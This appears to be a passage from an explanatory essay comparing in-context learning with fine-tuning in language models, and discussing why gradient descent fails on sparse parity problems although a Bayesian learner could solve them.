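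In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from artificial formal languages and tested whether the models assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually did better than learning from a prompt on the language the examples came from, and the two did equally well on related languages. Results from prompts varied much more between models and also depended on which symbols the language used, although the choice of symbols doesn't change the grammar.

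Two learning methods can reach similar accuracy with different biases. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Llama3-8B, an open language model, classified pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 by which side of a straight line they fell on. Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy with the same examples. But with few examples, the prompted model tended to classify pairs by which number was larger or by values it had already seen. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it continued the pattern regardless of the numbers. These habits probably come from pretraining. Fine-tuning weakened some of them and made the model's internal representations of items with the same label much more alike.

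Confavreux and colleagues also tested a version in which the label was the XOR of two such lines. Learning from the prompt was slower, but this problem is much easier than learning a hidden parity. Both numbers matter, so there is no hidden subset to find. Nearby pairs of numbers also usually have the same label, so a rule based on similarity can do well.

None of these studies shows that prompting or fine-tuning is better in general. A prompt helps when the pretrained model already has a procedure that suits the task, such as reversing a stated relation, and helps less when it doesn't. Fine-tuning can build a new procedure, but only if the training examples produce a useful gradient.

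Storage is unlikely to explain the difference between gradient descent and prompting on parities. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats a transformer's prompt as a weight update recomputed for each query, and fine-tuning as one fixed update. Information added by fine-tuning has to share the weights with what they already store, while a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. But storing which three of 50 bits a parity depends on takes only about 14 bits, and the difficulty is finding those three.

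### Better solutions with no path to them

Some researchers conclude from parity that gradient-trained models may, more generally, settle on solutions much worse than those an ideal Bayesian learner would find. The comparison between gradient descent and random draws of the weights suggests that training roughly approximates Bayesian inference, but large parities show that this can't always be true.

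For n = 1,000 and k = 10, a network with 11 hidden units has about 11,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, there are about 2^176,000 possible settings of the weights, at least one of which is correct. A hypothetical learner considers every setting and predicts each label by a majority vote among the settings that fit all earlier examples. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining settings, but never a correct one. The learner can therefore make at most about 176,000 mistakes, however many examples it sees.

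No computer could carry out this vote, but it shows that the data and a very unspecific prior are enough. Gradient descent, by contrast, has almost no chance of making progress on some of these parities, even with a million weights, steps and examples, according to Edelman and colleagues' bound. Finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve the predictions, so no series of small improvements leads to the answer.

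If predicting text involves problems of this kind, a language model would learn whatever solution it can assemble from parts that each improve its predictions, even when a better solution exists. Easier problems in the training data might act as a curriculum that leads the model to methods that work in general but aren't the most efficient.

One reply is that parity is untypical, because in most practical tasks finding part of the solution improves the predictions. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite work showing that language tasks usually have low sensitivity, and in their own tests, models fitted real sentiment labels within a few passes through the data but took much longer to fit random ones. Low sensitivity isn't enough to support the reply, because a parity of three bits in a long string also has low sensitivity, yet finding only one or two of those bits doesn't improve the predictions.

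There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond parity. Kim and colleagues' word-position task also stalled for a long time when the model trained on it alone. But a stall is much weaker evidence than a proof that gradient descent can't reach a solution, and adding an easier version of the task removed most of the stall. Large text collections contain many related tasks of different difficulty, so they may often include the easier tasks a model needs to learn the harder ones. Nobody knows how often they lack them, and the relevance of parity to large language models depends largely on this.
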